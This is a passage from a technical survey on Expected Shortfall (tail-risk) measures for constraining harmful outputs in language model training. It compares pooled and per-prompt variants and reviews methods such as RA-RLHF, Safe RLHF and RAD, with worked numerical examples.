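Chaudhary and colleagues trained a small model to complete film reviews positively, using values of α from 0.2 to 0.4. At these levels, reweighting can make no case more than five times as likely. Sentiment scores vary across all replies, so the tail average was not just the overall average rescaled. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a fixed set of texts (here positive reviews), from 46.3 to 48.6, which suggests a slight loss of fluency.

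Liu, Wu and colleagues argue that no single α suits every use. They recommend small values for medical or legal advice and larger ones for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes replies less helpful or less varied. Their solution is to train one model that takes α as an input, so that users can choose it without retraining. Training at a small α still requires enough samples from the tail.

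A developer can also combine several tail levels. Chittepu and colleagues use spectral risk measures, which average the whole range of losses with weights that never fall as the losses get worse. Equal weights on all losses give the plain average, and equal weights on only the worst fraction α give ES. Tselishchev (2019) notes in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* that, under mild conditions, every such measure is a weighted average of ES at different tail levels. In the running example, a weight of 0.99 on ES at α = 0.01 and 0.01 on ES at one in a million gives about 11.1, of which catastrophes supply 91 percent. Nearly all of that share comes from the one-in-a-million level, which ordinary samples cannot estimate, so combining levels restores the importance of catastrophes but doesn't make them easier to measure.

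Another weakness of the constraint that Chittepu and colleagues use in training is that a policy could satisfy it by greatly reducing ordinary harms while making catastrophes more frequent. The constraint compares the new policy's losses with a reference policy's at each quantile (the loss at a given rank from best to worst) and requires the total improvement to be large enough, but quantiles where the new policy is worse don't reduce this total. To avoid this problem, the developer would have to put most of the weight on the extreme quantiles.

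*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets users set targets at individual quantiles instead of averaging a tail. Like VaR, a quantile target doesn't measure losses beyond its quantile. In the running example, the loss is 1 at both the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, with or without the catastrophes.

Giving catastrophes their own loss removes the dilution. If L is 1000 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, and one output in a million is catastrophic, ES at α = 0.01 is 0.1, and it falls only if catastrophes become rarer. But this is a yes/no loss multiplied by 1000, so a ceiling on its ES is again a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. A ceiling of 0.01, for instance, allows at most one catastrophic output in ten million.

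### Reweighting prompts, outputs or both

A reply can be harmful because the prompt was difficult or because the sampling was unlucky, and often both play a part. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it sampled, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them. To test the effect of wording, another model rewrote each request in 25 ways, keeping the meaning about the same. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 0.19 under the most harmful rewrite.

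ES can treat these two sources of harm in different ways. Write m(x) for the average loss over all outputs to prompt x.

- Pooled ES is ES_α(L) over all pairs of a prompt and an output.
- ES across prompts is ES_α(m(x)), the average loss on the worst fraction α of prompts.
- Average per-prompt ES takes the worst fraction α of outputs to each prompt separately, and then averages the results over prompts.

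Pooled ES is always at least as large as either alternative, because each alternative takes the worst case over only a subset of the reweightings that pooled ES allows. In pooled ES, the adversary may choose any density w(x, y) that is at most 1/α and averages 1. For ES across prompts, the density may depend only on x. For average per-prompt ES, the density must also average 1 within each prompt, so the adversary cannot make any prompt more common.

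The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula leads to the same result. Pooled ES minimises t + E[(L − t)₊]/α over a single threshold t. Average per-prompt ES allows a separate threshold for each prompt, which can only lower the minimum. Tselishchev proves this inequality for mixtures of finitely many distributions and notes that the two sides are equal when all the components have the same VaR. For ES across prompts, the comparison at any fixed t is

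(m(x) − t)₊ ≤ E[(L − t)₊ | x]

because averaging first lets losses below t offset losses above it. Duchi and colleagues use this comparison to show that pooled reweighting is the more conservative choice. For rewards the inequalities are reversed, because CVaR is then the lowest reweighted average, as in the formulas in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026).

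The differences can be large. For example, with a yes/no harm and α = 0.01, two models might both average 5,000 harmful outputs per million. In the concentrated case, 1 percent of prompts lead to harm half the time and the rest never do. In the spread-out case, every prompt leads to harm with probability 0.005.

| | Pooled ES | ES across prompts | Average per-prompt ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
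| Spread-out | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Pooled ES is 0.005/0.01 = 0.5 in both cases. In the concentrated case, the worst 1 percent of prompts have an average harm of 0.5, so ES across prompts is 0.5. Each of these prompts has a per-prompt ES of 1, but they are only 1 percent of all prompts, so the average per-prompt ES is 0.01. In the spread-out case, every prompt has an average harm of 0.005 and a per-prompt ES of 0.5, so ES across prompts is 0.005 and the average per-prompt ES is 0.5. Under a ceiling of 0.1, both models would fail on pooled ES, but the spread-out model would pass on ES across prompts and the concentrated model would pass on average per-prompt ES.

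Papers don't always make clear which version they use. Liu, Wu and colleagues optimise average per-prompt ES, using a small network to predict a threshold for each prompt. They describe the earlier method of Chaudhary and colleagues as optimising the same quantity, but the algorithm that Chaudhary and colleagues ran draws one completion per prompt and keeps the lowest-scoring completions from the whole batch, which is the pooled version. Their main results are average scores on very negative or toxic prompts, so they measure performance on difficult prompts rather than ES in any of the three senses. Chittepu and colleagues pool prompts and outputs. Chen and colleagues also pool the variation between human ratings, so a reply can enter the tail because its raters were unusually strict.

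Duchi and colleagues argue against pooling when outcomes are noisy. In their toy problem, a standard fit predicts badly for a group that makes up 15 percent of cases, while the other 85 percent have very noisy outcomes. Pooled reweighting mostly selects majority cases that happened to have large errors, whereas reweighting by input alone finds the badly predicted group. This is a good reason to average out noise in a grader's ratings before calculating ES. It is a weaker reason to average over a language model's outputs, because the model itself produces that randomness, and a harmful reply drawn by chance still reaches a user.

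Averaging the loss over outputs can hide errors, as an example from Zhai and colleagues shows. A fixed classifier with 90 percent accuracy has an ES of 1 at α = 0.1. The alternative is to pick at random each time from five classifiers that are each 90 percent accurate, with at least four of them right on every input. ES across inputs then falls to 0.2, although the expected error rate is still 10 percent. Someone concerned with fairness might welcome this, since no input now fails consistently. But if each error were a catastrophe, the change would not have helped, and ES pooled over all outputs would still be 1.

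ES across prompts is also harder to estimate, because it requires many outputs per prompt. With n prompts and m outputs for each, the smaller of n and m limits how fast the error bound of Duchi and colleagues shrinks. If an evaluator draws ten outputs per prompt in the spread-out case, about 5 percent of prompts will have at least one harmful output, and so a measured harm of 0.1 or more. The worst 1 percent of prompts will appear to have an average harm of about 0.11, when the true figure is 0.005, and testing more prompts won't correct this. With only one output per prompt, the calculation gives pooled ES instead. Duchi and colleagues note that repeated outcomes are often impossible to collect when each input is a unique person. An evaluator can run the same prompt through a language model many times, but this is expensive.

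### How to choose

If the only grader gives a yes or no, limiting the probability of harm is simpler than limiting ES and equally strict. The ES formula is still useful for setting the limit. For example, a developer who wants the probability of harm to stay below one in 100,000 even if harmful cases become a hundred times as common needs that probability to be at most one in ten million before the change.

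ES is worth using when bad outputs vary in severity and are frequent enough to sample, as with abusive language that ranges from mild rudeness to threats. The tail level α should then be below the total probability of a bad output, because otherwise ES is only a rescaled average. It should also be large enough for the effective tail sample αn to contain a reasonable number of outputs. At α = 0.001, for example, 100,000 samples leave 100 in the tail. Much rarer catastrophes need a separate probability limit, and a way to estimate that probability without waiting for them to appear in ordinary samples.

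Pooled ES is the natural choice for limiting total harm. It doesn't depend on whether the harm is concentrated or spread out, and an upper bound on it also bounds the other two versions. ES across prompts is better for protecting groups of users that differ only in the prompts they send. It usually gives a tighter bound than pooled ES for such groups with a share of at least α, because random variation between outputs doesn't raise it.

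Per-prompt ES matters when users can repeat a request. Drawing k outputs and keeping the worst makes no output more than k times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the expected loss of the kept output is at most the per-prompt ES at α = 1/k. In the spread-out case, 100 attempts produce at least one harmful output with probability 0.39, below the bound of 0.5. The average of per-prompt ES over prompts is less informative about attackers, because they also choose their prompts. In the concentrated case this average is only 0.01, but an attacker who knows the bad prompts needs about two attempts to get a harmful output.

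To cover both kinds of choice, a developer can calculate the ES for each prompt, then take the ES of those values across prompts. This nested version is 1 in the concentrated case and 0.5 in the spread-out case. It doesn't replace pooled ES, because either can be larger, as *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) notes in its comparison of pooled and nested tail risks for decisions based on data. For example, if half of all prompts always have a loss of 5, and the other half have a loss of 10 with probability 0.005 and otherwise 0, then every prompt has an ES of 5 at α = 0.01. The nested value is therefore 5, while pooled ES is 6.25.

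## Training a model under an Expected Shortfall constraint

Once the developer has chosen the loss L, the tail level α and the ceiling d, training must maximise the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model, while keeping pooled ES at or below d. This is hard because the worst fraction α of outputs changes whenever the policy changes. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula handles this by treating the threshold t as another variable, so the trainer can search for a policy and a threshold together.

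In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) turned this idea into a training algorithm for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of an agent that acts in steps. Their agent minimises its expected total loss while keeping the ES of that total below a limit. The method works the same way for a language model with a reward and a separate loss.

### The Lagrangian

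The algorithm attaches a price λ, which cannot be negative, to exceeding the ceiling. The result is the Lagrangian:

J(π, t, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · ( t + E[(L − t)₊]/α − d )

The trainer looks for a saddle point, where no change to π or t would raise J and no change to λ would lower it. If the bracket is positive, the model is over the ceiling and raising λ lowers J. If the bracket is negative, the model is under the ceiling and λ falls towards 0, which leaves ordinary training for reward.

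At a fixed t and λ, maximising J over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with a modified reward:

r − (λ/α) · (L − t)₊

An output has no penalty if its loss is t or less. Each unit of loss above t adds λ/α to the penalty, which is 100λ at α = 0.01. In the running example, VaR is 1. Setting t to this value gives a catastrophe a penalty of 99,900λ and an ordinary bad reply no penalty.

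Surprisingly, it is correct that ordinary bad replies get no penalty when t = 1. They make up 2 percent of outputs, but the tail holds only 1 percent, so reducing their rate from 2 to 1.5 percent does not change ES. ES changes only when their rate falls below about 1 percent. In a real training run, t fluctuates around 1, and ordinary bad replies get a penalty of 100λ(1 − t) whenever t is below 1.

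### Updating the threshold, the policy and the multiplier

In each iteration, the algorithm draws N outputs from the current policy, scores them, and makes three changes. Let θ be the model's parameters, and let ∇ln π(y | x) be the gradient of the log-probability of output y, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Let r_i be the reward of output i after subtracting the penalty for drifting from π_ref. With step sizes a, b and c, the updates are:

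threshold: t ← t + a · λ · ( (number of L_i ≥ t)/(αN) − 1 )

policy: θ ← θ + b · (1/N) · Σ ( r_i − (λ/α)(L_i − t)₊ ) · ∇ln π(y_i | x_i)

multiplier: λ ← λ + c · ( t + (1/(αN)) · Σ (L_i − t)₊ − d )

Suppose N = 1,000 and α = 0.01, so the tail should hold ten outputs. If 25 outputs have losses at or above t, then t is too low and rises by 1.5aλ. If only four do, t falls by 0.6aλ. The policy update makes outputs with a high penalised reward more likely relative to the others. The multiplier rises when the estimated ES is above the ceiling and falls when it is below.

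The threshold updates fastest and the multiplier slowest. The policy therefore trains against a threshold close to its current VaR, and the multiplier changes slowly enough for the policy to adapt to it. A lagging threshold does fairly little harm, because a wrong t overstates ES and makes the constraint too strict. Keeping t from one iteration to the next also pools information across batches. At α = 0.01, a batch of 128 outputs has an effective tail sample of about one, so a threshold recalculated from each batch would depend on little more than the single worst output.

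Chow and Ghavamzadeh prove that the updates converge to a local saddle point if losses are bounded, the step sizes shrink at suitable rates and some policy meets the Expected Shortfall limit. They also cap λ, and if it settles at the cap, the algorithm doubles the cap and continues. If λ keeps rising, the model may be unable to meet the limit. The proof assumes infinitely many updates, so it doesn't certify a model after a finite training run.

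Training can stop at a local optimum because ES is concave in the output probabilities. Model A always has a loss of 1, and model B has a loss of 2 with probability 0.005 and otherwise 0. At α = 0.01 both have an ES of 1, so both meet a ceiling of 1. But mixing a little of B into A raises ES above the ceiling, and as B's share grows, ES climbs to almost 1.5 before it drops back to 1. Training that starts at A and moves in small steps can therefore stay there even if B has a much higher reward. The two models also need different values of the threshold t, 1 for A and 0 for B. At any fixed t, the constraint is linear in the output probabilities and this obstacle disappears, so restarting from several thresholds is a reasonable precaution.

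*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), a longer journal version, adds chance constraints, which limit the probability that the loss exceeds a fixed level. The penalty for a chance constraint is a flat λ on every output whose loss exceeds that level, regardless of by how much. A developer who wants an ES ceiling on ordinary harms and a separate probability limit on catastrophes can train with both penalties at once, each with its own multiplier.

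### The policy gradient and the worst-case reweighting

The policy update contains a gradient of ES, which takes two steps to derive. At the best threshold, a small change in t has no first-order effect on the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression. The gradient of ES is therefore the gradient of that expression with t held at VaR, written v below:

∇ES_α(L) = (1/α) · ∇E[(L − v)₊]

The policy determines how likely each output is, while the loss of a given output stays the same. Differentiating the probabilities and using ∇π = π · ∇ln π gives

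∇ES_α(L) = (1/α) · E[ (L − v)₊ · ∇ln π(y | x) ]

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived a sampling-based estimator of this kind. Q* has density 1/α above VaR and 0 below it, and outputs exactly at VaR contribute nothing because L − v is 0 there. The formula therefore becomes

∇ES_α(L) = E_Q*[ (L − v) · ∇ln π(y | x) ]

The gradient of the average loss is E[(L − b) · ∇ln π(y | x)], where the baseline b can be any constant. The ES gradient has the same formula, but with outputs drawn from Q* instead of P and b fixed at VaR.

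The baseline b matters more than in ordinary training. Under P, ∇ln π averages to zero, so b doesn't change the expected gradient and trainers choose it to reduce noise. Under Q*, that average is generally not zero, so b does change the expected gradient. In the earlier example with ten losses and α = 0.25, VaR is 2. With VaR as the baseline, outputs with a loss of 20 get a weight of 18 and those with a loss of 5 get a weight of 3, so training makes both less likely. With the tail average of 10.4 as the baseline, outputs with a loss of 5 would get a weight of −5.4 and training would make them more likely, even though moving probability from a loss of 5 to a loss of 0 lowers ES.

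*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) quotes another version of the gradient, which has no baseline. It is the average of ∇L over cases at or beyond VaR, which is the average of ∇L under Q*. This version applies when the parameters change each case's loss smoothly, as portfolio weights do. A language model's output is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a small change in the parameters usually leaves a sampled output unchanged or replaces it with a different one. Language model training therefore uses the version with ∇ln π.

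The estimator of Tamar and colleagues treats ES as the whole objective, but they say that standard penalty methods can extend it to constraints. Chow and Ghavamzadeh object that the estimator covers only continuous losses, gives a biased estimate of VaR and lacks a convergence proof. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) uses policy gradients for both the reward and the constraint, with a Rockafellar–Uryasev estimate of ES.

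All these estimators use only the outputs in the tail, and an output that never appears in a batch contributes nothing, however large its loss. Tamar and colleagues point out that their estimator can be used with importance sampling, which draws tail outcomes more often and corrects for the oversampling. They add that this becomes important when α is small.

The reweighting also amplifies errors in a learned loss. If the scorer mistakes a few harmless outputs for terrible ones, those outputs enter the tail and Q* multiplies their influence by up to 1/α. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* analyses an agent that learns its reward from human comparisons, some of which an attacker has flipped. Its bound on how far the agent falls short of the best policy includes a sampling-noise term that grows like 1/√α and a flipped-label term that grows like 1/α.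 Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the sampling-noise term about three times larger and the flipped-label term ten times larger.

### Safe RLHF and limits on expected cost

Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF limits the average loss instead of ES. As Chittepu and colleagues describe it, developers train a reward model on judgements of which reply is more helpful and a separate cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. For a fixed λ, the modified reward is r − λL, where L is the loss the cost model assigns, so every output's loss counts, including those of harmless outputs.

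Under a constraint on average cost, harmless replies can offset harmful ones, and negative costs make this easy. Chittepu and colleagues set the Safe RLHF limit at −10 in their experiments because the starting model's average cost was about 0. If 99 percent of a model's replies have a cost of −12 and the other 1 percent have a cost of 150, the average is −11.88 + 1.5 = −10.38, which meets the limit, while ES at α = 0.01 is 150. Lowering the cost of every harmless reply by 1 reduces the average as much as lowering the cost of every harmful reply by 99. Changes to harmless replies that stay harmless have no effect on ES.

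A developer can still offset worse replies with milder ones within the tail, but in the running example can no longer use the harmless 98 percent of replies to do this.

### Constraint or objective

Many methods that use ES in training optimise it directly, or optimise the average reward in the worst fraction α, instead of capping ES at d. The resulting models can differ considerably from those trained under a constraint. Under a constraint, λ falls to 0 once ES is well below d, and further training improves the reward. When ES is the objective, training still targets the worst outputs however mild they have become, and gives no weight to improvements in other outputs.

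A compromise is to maximise E[r] − λ · ES with a fixed λ, using the threshold and policy updates above without the multiplier update. The developer chooses how heavily to penalise tail risk but learns the resulting ES only after training, so meeting a particular ceiling may take several runs.

### Blindness to success

Making ES the objective creates another problem, which *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) calls blindness to success. Training only on the worst outcomes discards the runs in which the agent happened to do well, which may be the only examples of a better strategy.

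In an extreme case, training can stop altogether. Suppose a model fails 90 percent of the time with a loss of 1, succeeds otherwise with a loss of 0, and trains at α = 0.05. The whole tail consists of failures with the same loss, so VaR is 1, (L − v)₊ is 0 for every output, and the gradient is exactly zero. The model could learn from the one output in ten that succeeds, but those outputs contribute nothing to the ES gradient.

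Greenberg and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a gradual risk schedule, called soft risk, which starts near α = 1 and lowers α during training. In the example, ES at α = 0.95 is 0.9/0.95, and any reduction in the failure rate lowers it. As the failure rate falls, the schedule can lower α further. If it lowers α too fast, α drops below the current failure rate and the gradient vanishes again.

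The other remedy is to sample difficult training conditions more often, using a sampler based on the cross-entropy method. The trainer chooses a family of distributions over conditions, samples from one, finds the conditions that led to the worst results, adjusts the distribution to produce more of them, and repeats. Importance weights correct for the change in distribution, so the trainer still optimises the original ES. More of each batch falls in the tail, which reduces the noise in the gradient.

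In experiments across several domains, Greenberg and colleagues found that the combined method achieved better tail averages than a standard risk-averse method, needed fewer samples and eliminated blindness to success. They note that it requires some control over the training conditions and a suitable family of distributions. For a language model, the conditions are the prompts. Sampling dangerous prompts more often helps if catastrophes are concentrated on them, but not if catastrophes are equally rare on every prompt. Instead of favouring dangerous prompts, RePULSe, a later method for language models, trains a second model to produce harmful outputs.

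Constrained training is less prone to blindness to success, because its reward term averages over the whole batch. High-reward outputs become more likely even though they are not in the tail.

### An early language-model test

Chaudhary and colleagues applied the gradual schedule, but not the cross-entropy sampler, to language models in a method called RA-RLHF (risk-averse RLHF). In each iteration, the model writes one completion for each of B prompts, and a fixed reward model scores them. The algorithm updates the model on only the B₀ completions with the lowest returns. For an initial period B₀ = B, so training starts as ordinary RLHF. B₀ then shrinks at a constant rate until it reaches αB, rounded up. Chaudhary and colleagues also start from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, to give it more successes to learn from.

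In the runs with listed schedules, B₀ reaches its final size only after 95 percent of the iterations. A run labelled α = 0.2 therefore uses milder levels for most of training, and on average trains on roughly 60 percent of each batch.

The update also departs from the ES gradient. RA-RLHF uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each completion's return with a prediction from a second network, the critic. The critic learns only from the selected completions, so its predictions tend towards the typical return among bad completions instead of VaR. A completion in the tail therefore becomes more likely if its return is better than predicted. RA-RLHF is thus closer to ordinary training concentrated on the worst-performing prompts than to direct minimisation of ES.

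Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, to complete film reviews positively and to continue potentially toxic text without toxicity. They used three random seeds and measured average scores on the hardest prompts, which for film reviews were those with a sentiment score of −2.5 or lower.

| Hard-prompt score (higher is better) | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
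| Film reviews, sentiment | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw comments, non-toxicity | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxicity | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The toxicity gains are several times larger than the variation between seeds. The sentiment gain is larger but much less certain, at only about twice its standard error with three seeds. On the film reviews, perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 on the hard film-review prompts, but in a single run that covered only 70 percent of the training data because of a time limit.

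RA-RLHF also scored better than ordinary RLHF across all prompts, which is odd for a method designed to improve the tail. If both methods had reached their optimum with the same drift penalty, ordinary RLHF would have had the higher average reward after subtracting the penalty. Ordinary RLHF may have stopped short of its optimum, or RA-RLHF may have gained reward by drifting further from the reference model, which would fit its higher perplexity. A comparison at equal drift would show how much of the improvement comes from concentrating on the tail.

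These experiments use tail levels of 0.2 to 0.4 and report scores averaged over hard prompts, so they don't test protection against rare catastrophes. A model could do well on them and still give a catastrophic reply once in a million attempts.

### One model for many tail levels

Liu, Wu and colleagues, whose model takes α as an input, make ES the objective and set no limit on it. Their algorithm draws several replies per prompt and uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to update both the policy and the network that predicts the threshold. The outcome they average includes the drift penalty, which depends on the policy and so adds a term to the gradient. This term averages to zero in ordinary RLHF but not among tail outputs, for the same reason that the baseline matters under Q*.

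To let α influence the model, they add five sets of adjustments to some of its parameters, and another small network mixes them according to α. This adds about 1 percent to the 70 million parameters of Pythia-70M, the model in their main experiments. They train at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and test at levels in between. On a safety task that scores harmfulness, with lower and more negative scores being safer, the ES values were:

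| Training method | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.9 | −5.57 | −6.62 | −7.55 | −8.74 |
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.1 | −8.48 | −8.68 | −9.06 | −9.14 |
| RA-RLHF at the tested α | −8.58 | −8.73 | −9.10 | −9.21 |
| One model with α as input | −8.54 | −8.71 | −9.08 | −9.19 |

The single adjustable model and the model trained only at α = 0.1 are both almost as good as separate models trained for each level. The differences between these three rows are smaller than the variation between seeds, about 0.2, so a developer would lose little on this task by always using the strictest setting. The case for an adjustable α is better on film reviews, where at α = 0.8 the adjustable model has a tail-average positivity of 0.90 and the strict one 0.79. However, this difference is also smaller than the variation between seeds, which is 0.20 to 0.25 on that task.

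The model trained at α = 0.9 performs worst of the four even at α = 0.8, which is close to its training level. As with RA-RLHF, this suggests that concentrating on low-scoring replies makes training more effective in general, apart from any trade-off between the tail and the average. Liu, Wu and colleagues also applied their gradient at one fixed level at a time, and in most cases it did better than RA-RLHF's selection of the lowest-scoring completions.

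The paper proves that performance at an untested α inside the training range can't be much worse than at the neighbouring training levels. In the main experiments the range starts at 0.1, so this guarantee doesn't cover a user who sets α to 0.01. The paper lists how to choose α for a particular use as an unsolved problem, and recommends restricting users to a validated range.

### Replacing the limit on expected cost

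Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method from Chittepu and colleagues, replaces the limit on expected cost with a requirement that the policy's cost quantiles improve on the reference policy's by a set total amount. Weighting only the worst quantiles gives a version aimed at ES. A multiplier enforces the requirement, as in the Lagrangian method. The policy update adds a bonus for each tracked quantile that an output's cost doesn't exceed.

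Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained with three seeds on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. According to the cost model, 55 percent of replies were safe before this training, 93 percent after Safe RLHF, and 97 percent after RAD with ES weights. Compared with Safe RLHF, the ES version had a lower average cost in the tail but a higher average cost overall. Both differences were more than four times their standard deviation across seeds. This is the clearest sign among these experiments that a tail constraint leads to a different model from a constraint on the average. The ES version was somewhat less helpful, since the reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's replies higher.

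The comparison does not hold the strictness of the constraint constant. Safe RLHF's constraint required lowering the average cost by about 10, while RAD's required a weighted improvement of 10. An improvement of 10 in the tail may be easier or harder to achieve than one of 10 in the average, so the results do not separate the effect of where the constraint applies from the effect of how strict it is.

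Chittepu and colleagues also tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The ES version won 28.6 percent of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9 percent and tied the rest. That gap is well within the variation between seeds. A version whose weights rise smoothly towards the worst quantiles did better, winning 30.4 percent and losing 20.7 percent. Weighting the whole range may help because training then uses more than a few extreme outputs per batch. However, a model with 3 percent unsafe replies still produces plenty of failures in ordinary samples.

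In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues enforce quantile targets by adding terms to the reward, and they can do this for several kinds of reward at once. They report better results in the targeted tails of conversation and code-generation tasks, with overall performance maintained. Such a method suits a developer who wants to require, for example, that at most one reply in a thousand scores above 0.5. The quantile target doesn't limit how far those replies exceed 0.5, so that needs a separate constraint.

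All of these methods define the loss on the complete output. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead applies risk measures at each step of generation.

### Finding the threshold before training

Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, calculate the threshold once, in advance. They minimise ES_α(L) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with L as the negative of a reward. For a fixed t, the policy that minimises the Rockafellar–Uryasev version of this objective has a known form:

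π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( −(L(y) − t)₊ / (αβ) )

Substituting it back leaves a function of t alone:

G(t) = t − β · ln E_ref[ exp( −(L − t)₊ / (αβ) ) ]

The average E_ref is over outputs of the original model, so the trainer can sample and score them once, then search for the best t with very little computation. That t is the VaR of the model after training, so the original model's VaR would be the wrong choice. The trainer then does a single ordinary fine-tuning run with the reward −(L − t)₊/α. An earlier approach, Flow Density Control, recalculates the threshold and fine-tunes again several times.

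G can have more than one local minimum, so a gradient search won't always find the lowest, contrary to what Wang, De Santi and colleagues state. Suppose half of the original model's losses are close to 0 and half close to 1, with α = 0.1 and β = 1. Then G has a minimum of about 0.69 near t = 0, which corresponds to removing nearly all the high losses, and another of 1 near t = 1, which corresponds to leaving the model unchanged. A gradient search that starts above 1 stops at the second, worse minimum. Since t is a single number, it is easy to try a grid of values instead.

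The experiments covered image and molecule generators. Each method fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, for 82 GPU hours, and the ES objective targeted the worst 20 percent of images. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average reward from 0.271 to 0.852 overall and from −1.147 to −0.370 for the worst 20 percent. The two-stage method reached 0.850 overall and −0.306 for the worst 20 percent, with slightly less varied images. Most of the improvement in the worst images came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the ES objective added a small further gain.

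The same idea could be used for an ES constraint on a language model. For a single prompt and a given t and λ, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp((r − (λ/α)(L − t)₊)/β), so samples from the reference model could in principle determine t and λ before training. The calculation is more sensitive to errors in t when the tail level α is smaller. An error of δ in t can change the logarithm of an output's target probability by as much as 2δ/(αβ), which is twenty times as much at α = 0.01 as at the 0.2 of the image experiment. The samples must also contain the harmful outputs that the constraint is meant to prevent, because an output missing from them doesn't affect the calculated t or λ.

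## Reweighting step by step in long outputs and agent runs

A single loss can result from hundreds of random events. The model draws every token at random, and when it works as an agent, the responses of users and of tools such as web search are random too. ES treats a whole run as one case, so the worst-case reweighting changes the probabilities of entire runs. An adversary who can only change the probabilities at each step can produce the same reweighting, within a single budget for the whole run.

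### One budget for the whole run

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, consider an adversary who multiplies the probability of each possible next event at step t by a factor δ_t. The new probabilities at every step must still add up to 1, and along every possible run the factors must satisfy

δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ 1/α

The highest average total loss that this adversary can produce is the ES of the total loss.

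The probability of a run is the product of its step probabilities, so multiplying each step probability by a factor multiplies the run's probability by the product of those factors. Step changes within the budget therefore give a tail reweighting of whole runs. Conversely, any tail reweighting with density w splits into step changes. Let W_t be the average of w under P over all runs that share the same first t steps, and set δ_t = W_t / W_{t−1}. The product of these factors is W_T / W₀, which equals w because W_T = w and W₀ = 1.

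For example, take a run of two steps, each of which fails independently with probability 0.1 and adds a loss of 1 if it fails. Both steps fail with probability 0.01 and exactly one fails with probability 0.18. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs has an average loss of (0.01 · 2 + 0.09 · 1)/0.1 = 1.1. The adversary has a budget of 10 and can spend it in several ways:

| Strategy | Step 1 fails | Step 2 fails, if step 1 failed | Step 2 fails, if step 1 succeeded | Average total loss |
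|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All on step 1 | 1 | 0.1 | – | 1.1 |
| All on step 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Same factor (√10) on each failure | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Split that depends on step 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 |

In the last row, the adversary makes a failure at step 1 five times as likely, which leaves a factor of 10/5 = 2 for step 2 after a failure. The probability of a success at step 1 is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, so after a success the adversary has a factor of 10/0.56 ≈ 18 left, more than enough to make step 2 fail for certain. Using the same factor on both failures leaves this extra budget unused.

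The adversary must therefore be able to respond to the whole history. Chow and colleagues write each factor as depending only on the latest state and the one before it, which isn't always enough. For example, an uneventful step could come between the two risky ones, so that the latest state no longer records whether the first risky step failed. At α = 0.19 the ES is 1.05, but an adversary who sees only the latest state can reach no more than 0.63. For a language model, the state is normally all the text so far, which includes the history.

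### Tracking what is left

After a step with factor δ, the adversary faces the rest of the run with a budget of 1/(αδ), so the tail level has gone from α to αδ. In the last row of the table it goes from 0.1 to 0.5 after a failure and to 0.056 after a success. Chow and colleagues use a recursive formula, originally due to Pflug and Pichler, which for a loss that depends on the next state s reads:

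ES_α(L) = max over δ of Σ p(s) · δ(s) · ES_{αδ(s)}(L | s)

The factors δ(s) are at most 1/α and average 1 under the probabilities p(s). To apply the formula over many steps, a program has to track the remaining tail level as well as the ordinary state.

Keeping the original α instead can reverse a decision. Suppose a tool call fails in 5 percent of an agent's runs, and the other runs have no loss. After a failure, the agent can stop, with a certain loss of 10, or retry, with a 20 percent chance of losing 30 and otherwise no loss. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs includes every run with a failed call, so ES is half the average loss after a failure. That is 5 for stopping and 3 for retrying, so retrying is the better plan. But someone who calculates ES at α = 0.1 only after the call has failed gets 10 for stopping and 30 for retrying, and prefers to stop.

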